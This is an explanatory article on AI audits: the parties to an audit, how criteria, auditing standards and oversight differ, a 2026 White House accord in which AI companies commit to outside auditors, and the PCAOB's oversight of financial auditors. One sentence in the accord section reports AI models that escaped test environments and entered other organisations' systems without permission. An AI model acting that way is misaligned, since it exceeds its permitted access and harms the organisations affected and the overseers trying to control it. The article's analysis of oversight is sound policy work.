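# Audit standards for AI: who should set them, and how audits can be manipulated

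## What is an AI audit, and what is missing without a standard for it?

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI company's claims or practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a conclusion others can rely on. Developers of the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, have mostly judged the safety of those systems themselves. On 29 September 2026, six large AI companies signed an accord with the White House that includes a promise to bring in outside auditors, and on 3 December they agreed to hire them by the end of the year. There is no accepted standard for how these auditors must work, and no organisation is responsible for checking them.

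### The parties to an audit

An audit involves three parties. The auditee is the company whose systems, claims or practices are examined. The auditor is an outside person or firm with, at least in principle, no stake in the result. The third party is whoever relies on the result, such as a board of directors, a regulator, an insurer or a hospital deciding whether to buy a chatbot. These users need the audit because they cannot inspect the company themselves. They are also badly placed to judge the audit, since the auditee usually picks the auditor, pays the fee and controls much of what the auditor sees.

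Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, lists what such readers need to know before they can use a report: who did the work, whether those people had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and which they left out. Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells AI audits, but the list is sound regardless of who wrote it. A reader who does not know the scope may mistake a favourable report on one safeguard for a favourable report on the whole system.

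The Center for Democracy & Technology warned in *Assessing AI* (2025) that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) and "assurance" interchangeably, and that the terms could lose their meaning as a result. Some of the differences between them matter a good deal for what a reader can conclude.

An evaluation tests what an AI model can or will do, for example whether it can break into a simulated company network. An evaluator can simply report a score. An auditor may use that score as evidence, along with logs, training records, interviews and written policies, but must then judge whether the evidence supports the company's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accordingly examines the safety and security practices of AI companies, a broader subject than the behaviour of any one model.

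The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI companies' industry body, describes a form of outside assessment that has elements of both an evaluation and an audit. Under its members' safety frameworks, internal teams typically assess first a model's capabilities and then the safeguards against their misuse. The Forum wants third parties to confirm this work "where appropriate". Rerunning a capability test is an evaluation, but the work is much closer to an audit if the outsider also checks whether the safeguards work as the company has described and reaches a conclusion for others to use.

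A certification confirms that a product or company meets a published list of requirements. It can be based on an audit, but the certificate shows only that the product or company passed. Desai gives a recent example of the two being combined. The AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, now offer a joint package. It includes a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a firm's controls over matters such as security, and AIUC's own certification, which includes technical tests that the assessors repeat every quarter.

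A company's own safety report is none of these things, however detailed, because the company is reporting on itself. Hiring a consultant does not by itself change that. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, which describes a plan that the researcher Deborah Raji presented in 2021, notes that companies often have employees or consultants carry out internal audits. These audits typically happen before release and tend to focus on the needs of the intended users, leaving out other people the system may affect. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that an outside assessment could reduce the conflict of interest and bring in expertise the company lacks. Whether it does depends largely on the rules under which the outside assessor works.

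### Criteria, auditing standards and oversight

Discussions of AI audits often confuse criteria, auditing standards and oversight. Criteria are the rules or claims against which the auditor measures the company. An auditing standard sets requirements for the auditor, covering how much evidence to gather, what independence requires, what access the auditor must have and what the report must contain. An oversight body registers auditors, inspects their completed audits and disciplines those who did them badly. In American accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this for the auditors of listed companies and also writes their auditing standards.

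Suppose a company promises that its model will give a usable answer to fewer than 1 in 100 requests for help in making a dangerous pathogen. That is a precise criterion, but without an auditing standard, each auditor decides how many requests to try. One auditor might draw 50 at random from a large pool, and another might draw 5,000.

Suppose the model answers 2 requests in 100, so the company has broken its promise. The first auditor will pass the model only if it answers none of the 50 requests, because a single answer in 50 is already 2%. The chance of that is 0.98 to the power of 50, so the small audit misses the problem about 36% of the time. The second auditor can expect around 100 answers and will pass the model only if there are fewer than 50, which practically never happens. An audit conclusion that misses or conceals a real problem is a false clearance.

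The small audit can also err in the other direction. If the model answers only 1 request in 200, the company has kept its promise, but there is still about a 22% chance (1 − 0.995^50) that the model answers at least one of the 50 requests. The auditor would then report a breach that does not exist, which is a false finding. The term also covers reporting a real problem as much larger than it is. Neither auditor has cheated, and both can truthfully write that they tested the model against the company's promise.

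If there were a strict auditing standard but no criterion, the company might have promised only "appropriate safeguards". The auditor could draw 5,000 requests, keep careful records and find that the model answers 2 in 100, but would have no basis for calling that a pass or a failure. If there were only an oversight body, it could register both auditors, read their files and strike off anyone who took a secret payment from the company, but it would have no agreed grounds for faulting the test with 50 requests. If there were a criterion and a standard but no oversight, an auditor could run 50 requests, write "5,000" in the report, and probably face no consequences.

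Illinois has passed an AI safety law that requires developers to undergo an audit. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column first published in the *Chicago Tribune*, Bramwell (2026) objects that the profession the law describes "does not exist". Passing a law that requires audits takes less time than training people to do them and agreeing on what counts as doing them properly.

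### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general) is two pages long, and one page is filled with signatures. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI; the December statement lists SpaceX instead of xAI. Duball calls the same pact the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

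It followed a run of accidents. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounts, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes in some detail. The accord itself came without dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Put together, the layers and the dates look like this:

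| Layer | What the company should have | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks; measures to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards for them by 31 January 2027 |
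| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes what they find | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | An independent outsider who assesses whether the controls are working | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports from the control teams and from the internal and external auditors, and who see that the company fixes the problems | Committee meeting to review compliance, as an aim, by 31 January 2027 |

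("Alignment" here means, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

Large companies have long arranged their financial controls in a similar way. Managers run the controls, internal auditors check them, outside auditors check them again, and both sets of auditors report to a committee of directors. In the third layer, the outsider also has to judge whether the company's controls work. That is a real audit question because it is about the company, and a benchmark score for a model would not answer it.

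Still, the pledges are voluntary. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism among the announcements. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. In the same remarks, he said the models are so complex that it is very hard for someone to come in and get into them, although the pact depends on outsiders doing that. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the pact as a start. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

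In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the Biden White House a set of voluntary commitments, some of which called for third-party oversight of commercial AI systems. Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord has more structure and now has dates, but it is hardly more specific about who the auditor would be or what the auditor would have to do.

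### What the accord leaves open

The accord does not define who may do the work. "Auditor or evaluator" could cover an accounting firm, a cybersecurity assessor, a university group or a nonprofit that tests models. Desai thinks technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and the evidence for them, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. A company could satisfy the third layer with either kind of firm, but the examinations would be very different. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) noted the day after the signing that the pact names no auditors, and the list of December commitments does not name any either.

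Independence has no definition either. Desai worries about a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls, then agrees to a narrow scope for examining them, tests them and issues a favourable report. Everything in that report might be accurate, but the firm would still be assessing its own work. Most people would say that a salaried employee of the company being audited is not independent. It is harder to judge a firm that earns far more from advising an AI company than from auditing it, or an evaluator that depends on the company for continued access to its models. Under the accord, the companies themselves decide where to draw the line.

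What the auditor must test is even vaguer. The first layer names areas of risk, such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, but doesn't define adequate performance in any of them. The companies are to do that themselves, in "minimum internal standards", so the less a company demands of itself, the easier its audit is to pass. Each company hires its auditor by 31 December, but the internal standards the auditor could measure its controls against need not exist until a month later, so an auditor may sign a contract before the criteria are written. Early hiring could help, because the auditor could point out that a draft standard is too loose to test. But an auditor who helps to write the company's standard ends up close to the arrangement that Desai warns against.

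The timetable sets a deadline for hiring the auditors but, as Stan points out, not for finishing the audit. Signing an engagement letter on 31 December would meet the deadline, even if the examination took place in the spring or a year later. The board committee could hold its first compliance review at the end of January, before the outside auditor has reported anything to it.

The audit's findings may also go unpublished. In Mascellino's account, the external auditor's findings go to the board committee, whose members owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. None of the dates on the December list is for a public report. An audit seen only by the board can still do some good, because directors may learn of a weakness that managers had played down. But customers, regulators and the public would learn only that an audit took place, not whether it was the one with 50 requests or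 the one with 5,000.

### The auditors' complaint

Some of the sharpest criticism of these gaps has come from auditors. On 6 November 2026 Desai argued that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins and independent review of the assessors' quality. Three days later, Federal News Network published *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, who uses the full title to request that the accord set rules "for people like me".

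Both executives work for firms that sell audits to technology companies. Schellman provides the accredited AI assurance that Desai's article covers, as a note above the article discloses. Tighter rules on qualifications would probably bring such firms business and might shut out competitors, including small research groups that know the models well but have never sought accreditation. Activity in the market is already picking up. In the same week, EY, one of the largest accounting firms, published guidance for directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).

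Self-interest does not make the complaint wrong, and Sullivan's commentary openly acknowledges that a credible audit market benefits careful auditors commercially, by protecting them from "being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly. The same problem arises in other markets where buyers cannot judge quality. A thorough audit costs more than a shallow one, so if the two reports look alike from outside, a company that mainly wants a favourable report has little reason to pay for the thorough one. The careful firm then either loses the client or starts doing less thorough work.

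People who don't sell audits had reached similar conclusions earlier. Raji's 2021 proposal included three things the accord lacks: an independent board to certify auditors, set audit standards and oversee the audit process; a national system for reporting incidents; and a legal right for certified auditors to access data.

There are reasonable arguments for waiting to write a standard, but they apply mostly to the criteria and the choice of tests, and much less to rules for the auditor's conduct. The Center for Democracy & Technology cautioned in September that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most or how they might arise. A standard written now could lock in poor tests, and companies would then tailor their models and paperwork to pass them. Another worry,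 which Desai shares, is that if audits are too expensive for smaller developers, the scheme will leave gaps across the market. But a standard could forbid a firm to audit controls that it designed, or require it to state how many requests it tried, before anyone settles how to measure a model's skill at hacking.

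## How does accounting oversee its auditors, and why was the system built?

Until 2002, American audit firms mostly checked one another. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, started a peer review programme in 1977, under which each firm that audited listed companies had another firm review its work every three years. The reviewers looked at the firm's quality control, meaning the training, supervision and internal checks meant to keep all its audits sound, and read the files of some finished audits. They skipped audits that were the subject of a lawsuit, although those were among the most likely to have gone wrong.

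The Public Oversight Board, a small panel funded by the profession, supervised the programme. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market, wanted the panel to review whether the largest firms were following the rules on independence from their clients. The AICPA section that funded the panel refused to pay for those reviews.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

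Enron, an energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. It had used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world.

In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. An audit partner who refused to approve the accounts would have put all of that income at risk. Andersen had also charged Enron for advice on some of the partnerships and then audited the results. Desai fears much the same conflict in AI audits.

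Carl Bass, one of Andersen's central accounting specialists, objected to how Enron accounted for certain deals, but the firm's Houston team went ahead anyway, and Andersen took Bass off Enron questions after Enron complained. In a June 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Demetrios Logothetis said that Andersen's local offices had become too independent and its partners had strong financial incentives of their own, so the firm could not ensure that its teams used the right accounting answer even when people knew it.

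Peer review caught none of this. In January 2002, a month after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that Deloitte, a rival firm, had reviewed Andersen's quality control and found it sound.

Andersen's staff had meanwhile shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then little of the firm remained. Andersen had also audited WorldCom, a telephone company that disclosed an accounting fraud of several billion dollars in June 2002. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously a few weeks later.

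The Act bars audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also requires a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, which managers often did before. The company still pays the auditor, so Congress reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it. The Act's other large change was to take oversight of auditors away from the profession.

### Who does what

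Three bodies share the work. The NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a federal report on how to hold AI developers to account, describes how they fit together:

- The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private nonprofit, writes the rules that companies must follow in their accounts. In the terms of an AI audit, these are the criteria.
- The PCAOB, also a nonprofit corporation, writes the rules that auditors must follow when they check those accounts. It also registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors.
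- The SEC, a government agency, recognises the FASB's rules as authoritative and supervises the PCAOB.

Suppose a software company collects $3 million on 1 January for three years of service. Under the FASB's rules, it can generally count about $1 million as revenue in the first year. The PCAOB's standards govern how the auditor checks the reported revenue, for instance by reading the contract and confirming its terms with the customer. If the company reports the whole $3 million as first-year revenue and the auditor misses the error, the SEC can pursue the company, while the PCAOB can pursue only the auditor.

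The SEC appoints the five members of the PCAOB's board. The board's standards and annual budget take effect only with the SEC's approval, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Unveils Draft Strategic Plan for 2026–2030, Seeks Public Feedback*. By law, exactly two members must be certified public accountants. This rule, a direct response to the years of self-regulation, gives the board some members who know the trade but keeps accountants from outvoting the others.

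### What an auditing standard looks like

When the PCAOB opened in 2003, it had no standards of its own, so it adopted the profession's existing ones as a stopgap. Some of them lasted for two decades. In August 2024, the SEC approved AS 1000 to replace several of the most basic ones (*Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Auditing Standard 1000*, 2024). AS 1000 sets out the auditor's general responsibilities and contains no accounting rules.

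Under AS 1000, the auditor must obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, but not certainty, and a misstatement is material if it is big enough to matter to a reasonable investor. The auditor must be independent, competent and professionally sceptical, which includes not accepting unpersuasive evidence because the managers seem honest.

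Much of this requires judgement, but some requirements are easy to check. The auditor has to keep a file of the work and complete it within 14 days of releasing the report, down from 45. The shorter deadline leaves less time to fill gaps in the file afterwards, and it gives inspectors a fixed record to examine. Without that record, the auditor who tests 50 requests and writes "5,000" in the report would be very hard to catch.

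Other standards cover particular stages of an audit. AS 3105, for example, sets out what the auditor must do when a clean opinion is not justified. If the accounts are sound apart from one significant problem, the auditor gives a qualified opinion that describes the exception. If they are misleading as a whole, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. An auditor who could not get enough evidence may have to disclaim, which means giving no opinion, and should ordinarily do so if the client significantly restricted the work. A company that withholds evidence therefore risks a report telling investors that the auditor could not reach a conclusion.

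### Registration and inspection

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. In its application, the firm names its listed clients and the fees they pay, describes its quality control and agrees to hand over documents when the board asks for them. It then files a report every year. About 1,500 firms are registered, according to a critique published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and written by someone who sat on the board for more than four years. Some registered firms stop filing reports and paying fees. In January 2025, the SEC approved a rule that lets the board treat these firms as if they had asked to leave the register (*Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval on Constructive Requests*, 2025).

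Most of the PCAOB's staff work on inspections. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. Six firms are currently in the annual group. In 2024, inspectors visited 232 firms and examined 930 audits, an average of about four per firm, though they examined far more at the largest firms.

Inspectors have traditionally favoured audits that look risky, adding some at random so that firms cannot predict which ones they will open. Logothetis calls the selected audits "a non-statistical sample". This is a sensible way to find bad work with a limited staff, but it makes the results hard to interpret, because if inspectors find serious faults in 20% of the audits they open, the share among all the firm's audits could be much lower.

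In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, describes how inspectors' criticisms become a public report. Inspectors first send the criticisms to the firm on comment forms, and the firm responds. The firm later receives a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board, which can change the findings. Once the report is final, the firm has up to 30 more days to ask the SEC to review it before the public sees it.

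Part I.A, the most important part of the published report, lists audits in which the inspectors judged that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The client's accounts may still have been correct, in which case the auditor reached the right conclusion partly by luck.

Much of the inspection record stays confidential. The report does not name the clients whose audits fell short, so investors can learn that a firm did several poor audits but not whether any were of companies they invest in. Criticisms of the firm's quality control go into a separate part, which the board keeps secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. The comment forms, the draft report and the firm's objections are secret by law. Congress accepted this secrecy partly to encourage firms to be open with inspectors and to fix problems quickly. The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell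 whether the board softened its criticisms between the draft and the final report.

### Investigations and penalties

If an inspection or a tip points to something worse than a weak audit, the PCAOB can open an investigation. It can demand testimony and working papers from the firm and its staff, and refusing to cooperate is itself an offence. The board can censure a firm, fine it, order training, or revoke its registration, which ends its business with listed companies. It can also bar individuals from the field.

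The Act originally capped fines for an ordinary violation at $100,000 for a person and $2 million for a firm. For intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent conduct, the caps were $750,000 and $15 million. All of these caps rise with inflation. Firms can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Disciplinary hearings are normally closed, so the public may not hear about a case until it is over.

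Until 2024, the board could punish a firm for negligence but often could not charge the people responsible unless they had acted recklessly. The SEC (2024) approved a change that lets the board charge individuals whose negligence directly and substantially contributed to a firm's violation.

### The fee

The PCAOB gets most of its income from the accounting support fee, a compulsory annual charge on listed companies and brokers, and none from Congress. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) puts the year's budget at $362.1 million and the fee at $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million. That averages about $33,000 for each of the roughly 8,400 companies that pay it, but the charge depends on a company's market value, so the largest pay far more and many small ones pay very little.

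This arrangement solves the old Public Oversight Board's problem. Neither an audit firm nor a listed company can stop paying because it dislikes an inspection report. SEC chairman Paul Atkins makes a fair point that the fee "functions as a tax", in a statement reproduced in King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. A private body that can in effect levy a tax needs someone to control how much it takes.

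The SEC oversees the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and approves its budget. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes the process for 2026, which began in March 2025 when the PCAOB outlined its plans. The SEC gave guidance, reviewed a preliminary budget and returned it with comments in November. The board adopted its budget in December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026, after the financial year had begun.

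### A private corporation with public powers

Congress declared in the Act that the PCAOB is not a government agency. That let the board pay salaries high enough to attract experienced auditors, but it also raised a constitutional question, because the board can make binding rules, collect compulsory fees and put firms out of business.

*Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* settled whether the board was part of the government. Beckstead and Watts, a small accounting firm in Nevada, received a critical inspection report and was then formally investigated. The firm and the Free Enterprise Fund, a nonprofit to which it belonged, sued to have the board declared unconstitutional. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, both sides agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, regardless of what the Act called it.

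The dispute was therefore about who could dismiss the board's members. Under the Act, the SEC could remove a member only for serious misconduct or failure. The Court assumed that the president could remove an SEC commissioner only for good cause. So a president who thought the board was doing a bad job could not dismiss its members, or dismiss the commissioners merely for keeping them on. In 2010, the Court held 5–4 that this double protection left the president with too little control over people who exercise executive power.

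The Court struck out only the protection for board members, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will, and left the rest of the Act in place. It also upheld the SEC's right to appoint them. A nonprofit can therefore hold this kind of power over auditors if officials appoint its leaders as the Constitution prescribes and someone who answers to the president supervises those leaders and can remove them. These requirements don't apply to a purely voluntary body, such as a certification company whose clients are free to leave.

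The ruling makes the board more accountable and more political. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that the board has been shaken up before when administrations changed. In the latest shake-up, the SEC replaced all but one member and made Logothetis, a retired EY partner, the chairman. Members' terms are staggered to provide continuity, but that does little if the SEC can replace most of the board at once.

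### The attempt to abolish it

In April 2025, House Republicans proposed closing the PCAOB and moving its work into the SEC. The House Financial Services Committee approved the plan 30 to 22, along party lines, according to CFO Brew's *House Republicans advance measure to eliminate PCAOB* (2025). The plan became part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending package that the House passed 215 to 214 on 22 May, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025).

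The plan failed on procedure, without a Senate vote on its merits. Republicans were using a budget process that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, but under the Byrd Rule, such a bill may contain only budget matters. On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the PCAOB provision broke this rule. The provision would then have needed 60 votes to survive, which it had almost no chance of getting (Flook, 2025, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*).

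Supporters of the merger thought the SEC could do the same work without a second bureaucracy. Atkins told Congress that the SEC was fully capable of it but would need the resources. *SEC Staff Preparing in Case PCAOB Is Eliminated* (Thomson Reuters, 2025) reports that the SEC had asked for $100 million in case it had to take over the work. The PCAOB's budget that year was $400 million, so either the SEC expected enormous savings or it would have done much less inspection.

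The law firm Gunderson Dettmer's *House Votes to Eliminate PCAOB* describes a more specific objection from Caroline Crenshaw, then the only Democrat on the SEC. She argued that the SEC lacked the tools to replicate some of the board's powers, such as inspecting auditors in China. Many Chinese companies sell shares in New York, and the PCAOB had spent years negotiating for access to their auditors' files. Erica Williams, the PCAOB's chair at the time, also warned that it was a bad time to disrupt the people who check auditors, because the risk of fraud rises when the economy is tight.

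### The case for reform

The former board member's article for the Cato Institute is the most detailed case against the PCAOB as it was until 2025. Cato is not neutral, since it had opposed the board in a Supreme Court case, but the author saw the board's work firsthand.

One complaint is that the budget grew by 40% between 2022 and 2025, and the author considers the SEC's power to approve it ineffective. That was a reasonable reading of those years, but it is harder to defend now because the SEC cut the 2026 budget by 9.4% and, as CFO Dive reports, the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports a further budget cut, which the SEC has yet to approve. The SEC could control spending all along, and how strictly it did so depended on who was running it.

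The author also objects that inspectors care too much about paperwork. They report a deficiency when an auditor cannot show that a procedure took place, even if the auditor reached the right conclusion another way. As evidence, the author points out that over the past decade, inspectors found more deficiencies while fewer companies had to correct their published accounts. This could mean that the deficiencies were trivial, but it could also mean that poor audits left errors hidden, since a company corrects its accounts only after someone finds the error.

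The article reports that about 27% of the board's enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 concerned minor infractions such as late forms, and that these cases brought in only 6% of the fines. The author sees this as wasted effort, but the minor cases may have taken little staff time, since late-form cases are probably quick to prove, and more serious cases brought in the other 94% of the fines. The number of orders doesn't show how many hours the staff spent on each kind.

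The complaint about the board's leadership is stronger. Its chair is also its chief executive, and only the chair can call a meeting, so the other four members have little power to question how the organisation runs. Investors often object to the same arrangement at listed companies. The author would merge the PCAOB into the SEC within three years. Failing that, the author would separate the jobs of chair and chief executive, let any member call a meeting, leave enforcement to the SEC and inspect fewer individual audits at firms with good quality control.

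### The overhaul of inspections

The new board has partly adopted the last of those ideas. Logothetis argues that inspectors have been reading a limited number of files and guessing from them how well the whole firm works. He wants them to examine the firm's quality control system directly and use individual audits to check whether it works in practice. For example, a firm that gives its staff too many clients will produce many weak audits, and an inspector who looks at staffing may notice the problem sooner than one who reads the files afterwards. In remarks on the board's *Supplemental Request for Comment*, the chairman said he hoped to pilot the approach in 2027 and introduce it fully in 2028.

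A standard called QC 1000 sets out how an audit firm must design, run and evaluate its quality control. It will replace rules that the profession wrote before Enron, which remain in force until 15 December 2026. The SEC approved QC 1000 in September 2024, but the PCAOB postponed it for a year after firms complained about the cost. Hester Peirce, a Republican SEC commissioner, had voted against it. She agreed that the old rules were outdated and that audit deficiency rates were troublingly high, but thought the new standard still needed work (Peirce, 2024).

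The board then relaxed its quality-control standard, QC 1000. Under changes that the PCAOB (2026) adopted in September, firms that do no audits under its rules no longer have to design a quality-control system for such audits. A firm that finds a fault in one audit has to look for the same fault in others only if the fault could have left the auditor with too little evidence or the wrong conclusion. The board also dropped a requirement for the largest firms to have an outsider assess their evaluation of their own quality control. The SEC gave its final approval on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026).

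The audit firms' association, the Center for Audit Quality (2026), supported the changes as balanced. Investor groups had accepted a delay but warned the board not to use it as a pretext for broader revisions. Exempting firms that do no relevant audits from the rule seems harmless. Removing the outside check is harder to justify when inspections are about to rely more on quality control, because only insiders now evaluate a firm's system until an inspector arrives.

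Deloitte's reviewers set a worrying precedent for the new approach when they approved Andersen's quality control while its Enron audit was failing. Unlike those reviewers, PCAOB inspectors do not compete with the firms they inspect, and Logothetis promises that they will keep reading individual files, possibly more of them in some cases. The plan's success will depend on how many files they open, because a firm with an excellent system on paper may not follow it when a client is worth $1 million a week.

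The latest inspection results have added to the doubts. Among the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At EY it fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Kramer estimates the odds that chance alone explains the overall drop from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000. That calculation assumes inspectors choose audits at random. They don't, so a change in which audits they chose could also explain some of the drop.

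The firms may really have improved, as their results had been getting better for two years. Kramer doubts that this explains all of it, because the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. He also notes that the board dated the four reports over nine weeks, when a year earlier all four had carried the same date. He suggests that firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings its inspectors had proposed. He admits that this is speculation, and because the process is secret, neither the PCAOB nor the firms' critics can easily settle the matter in public. The firms can show the draft findings to the audit committees of the companies they audit, and Kramer advises those committees to ask for them.

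## Does overseeing auditors make audits more truthful?

Most of the evidence suggests that overseeing auditors makes audits more truthful, although the size of the effect is uncertain. Several studies found signs of better auditing after the PCAOB started its inspections, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India cut false reports by about 80%. The experiment is easier to interpret because the researchers could measure the pollution themselves. To judge a financial audit the same way, they would need to know the true state of the company's accounts and everything the auditor did to check them. Outsiders normally see only the auditor's opinion, which is almost always favourable.

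PCAOB inspectors see the auditor's files. Aobdia, an accounting researcher who tested common measures of audit quality against inspection data, considers the data an accurate measure of the audit process. But the number of faults inspectors report also depends on how closely they look. In 2010 the PCAOB told them to pay more attention to how auditors check a company's internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) calculated that the share of inspected Big Four audits with a fault of this kind then rose from about 4% in 2010 to about 33% in 2013. Audits are unlikely to have worsened that much in three years, so closer inspection probably explains at least part of the rise.

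For the same reason, the fall in the Big Four's overall rate to 8% in 2025 does not by itself show that audits improved. When the rate fell the year before, the PCAOB published a staff study of the improvement. Kramer points out on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the PCAOB has published nothing similar about the latest fall, which was twice as large. Researchers have mostly looked for the effects of oversight outside the inspection reports.

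### Auditors whom the PCAOB could not inspect

Within the United States, it is hard to compare auditors under PCAOB inspection with similar auditors outside it, because every auditor of a listed company comes under the same regime. The PCAOB is also supposed to inspect the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, but some governments, including China's for many years, would not let the inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors in those countries with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect.

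The study measured how often auditors issued a going-concern opinion, which warns that a company may not survive the next year, and how often they reported a material weakness in internal controls, meaning one serious enough to let a significant error into the accounts. It also measured earnings management, where managers adjust the accounts to make profits look higher or steadier. Researchers usually estimate this from the part of the profit not yet received in cash, and treat unusually large amounts as suspicious.

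Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings of both kinds, and their clients' accounts showed less earnings management. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups of auditors before the inspections began. The effect appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

The lack of an earlier difference makes it less likely that the inspected auditors were already better, but it does not rule out some other change in the countries that admitted the inspectors. The measures are a bigger problem, because a growing company with many unpaid invoices can look as if it is managing its earnings, and a going-concern warning is only an improvement if the company is really in danger. An auditor who fears inspectors might warn too freely for self-protection. Lamoreaux's count would still rise, but auditors would be missing fewer troubled companies while wrongly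 flagging more sound ones.

### Whether the extra warnings were right

DeFond and Lennox tried to check whether overseeing auditors makes audits of internal controls more truthful. An auditor who finds a material weakness in a company's internal controls must issue an adverse opinion. Between 2005 and 2010, the share of Big Four clients that received one fell from 10.0% to 1.9%. This may have been because companies fixed their controls, but the SEC suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses, so the PCAOB told its inspectors to look harder.

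DeFond and Lennox examined 13,933 opinions on internal controls that 102 audit firms issued for the financial years 2010 to 2013. They looked at whether a firm issued more adverse opinions after inspectors criticised its work on internal controls. They compared each firm with its own record and removed changes that affected all firms in the same year, so the result does not simply reflect differences between good and bad firms.

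The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% when inspectors had found such faults in 2.7% of the audits they examined, and 5.2% when they had found them in 38.5%. Criticism of other parts of a firm's audits had no such effect. The firms therefore seem to have responded to the specific criticism, and not just to the embarrassment of a bad report.

DeFond and Lennox tested whether clients deserved the extra adverse opinions by looking at companies that later had to correct their accounts. They reasoned that a material error can get into the accounts only if the controls are weak. Auditors issued more adverse opinions to these companies after harsh inspection reports, but the increase was not significantly different for companies that never corrected their accounts. Some of those companies may also have had weak controls that had not yet caused an error. The result is therefore consistent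 with more careful auditing, but some of the extra adverse opinions may have been wrong.

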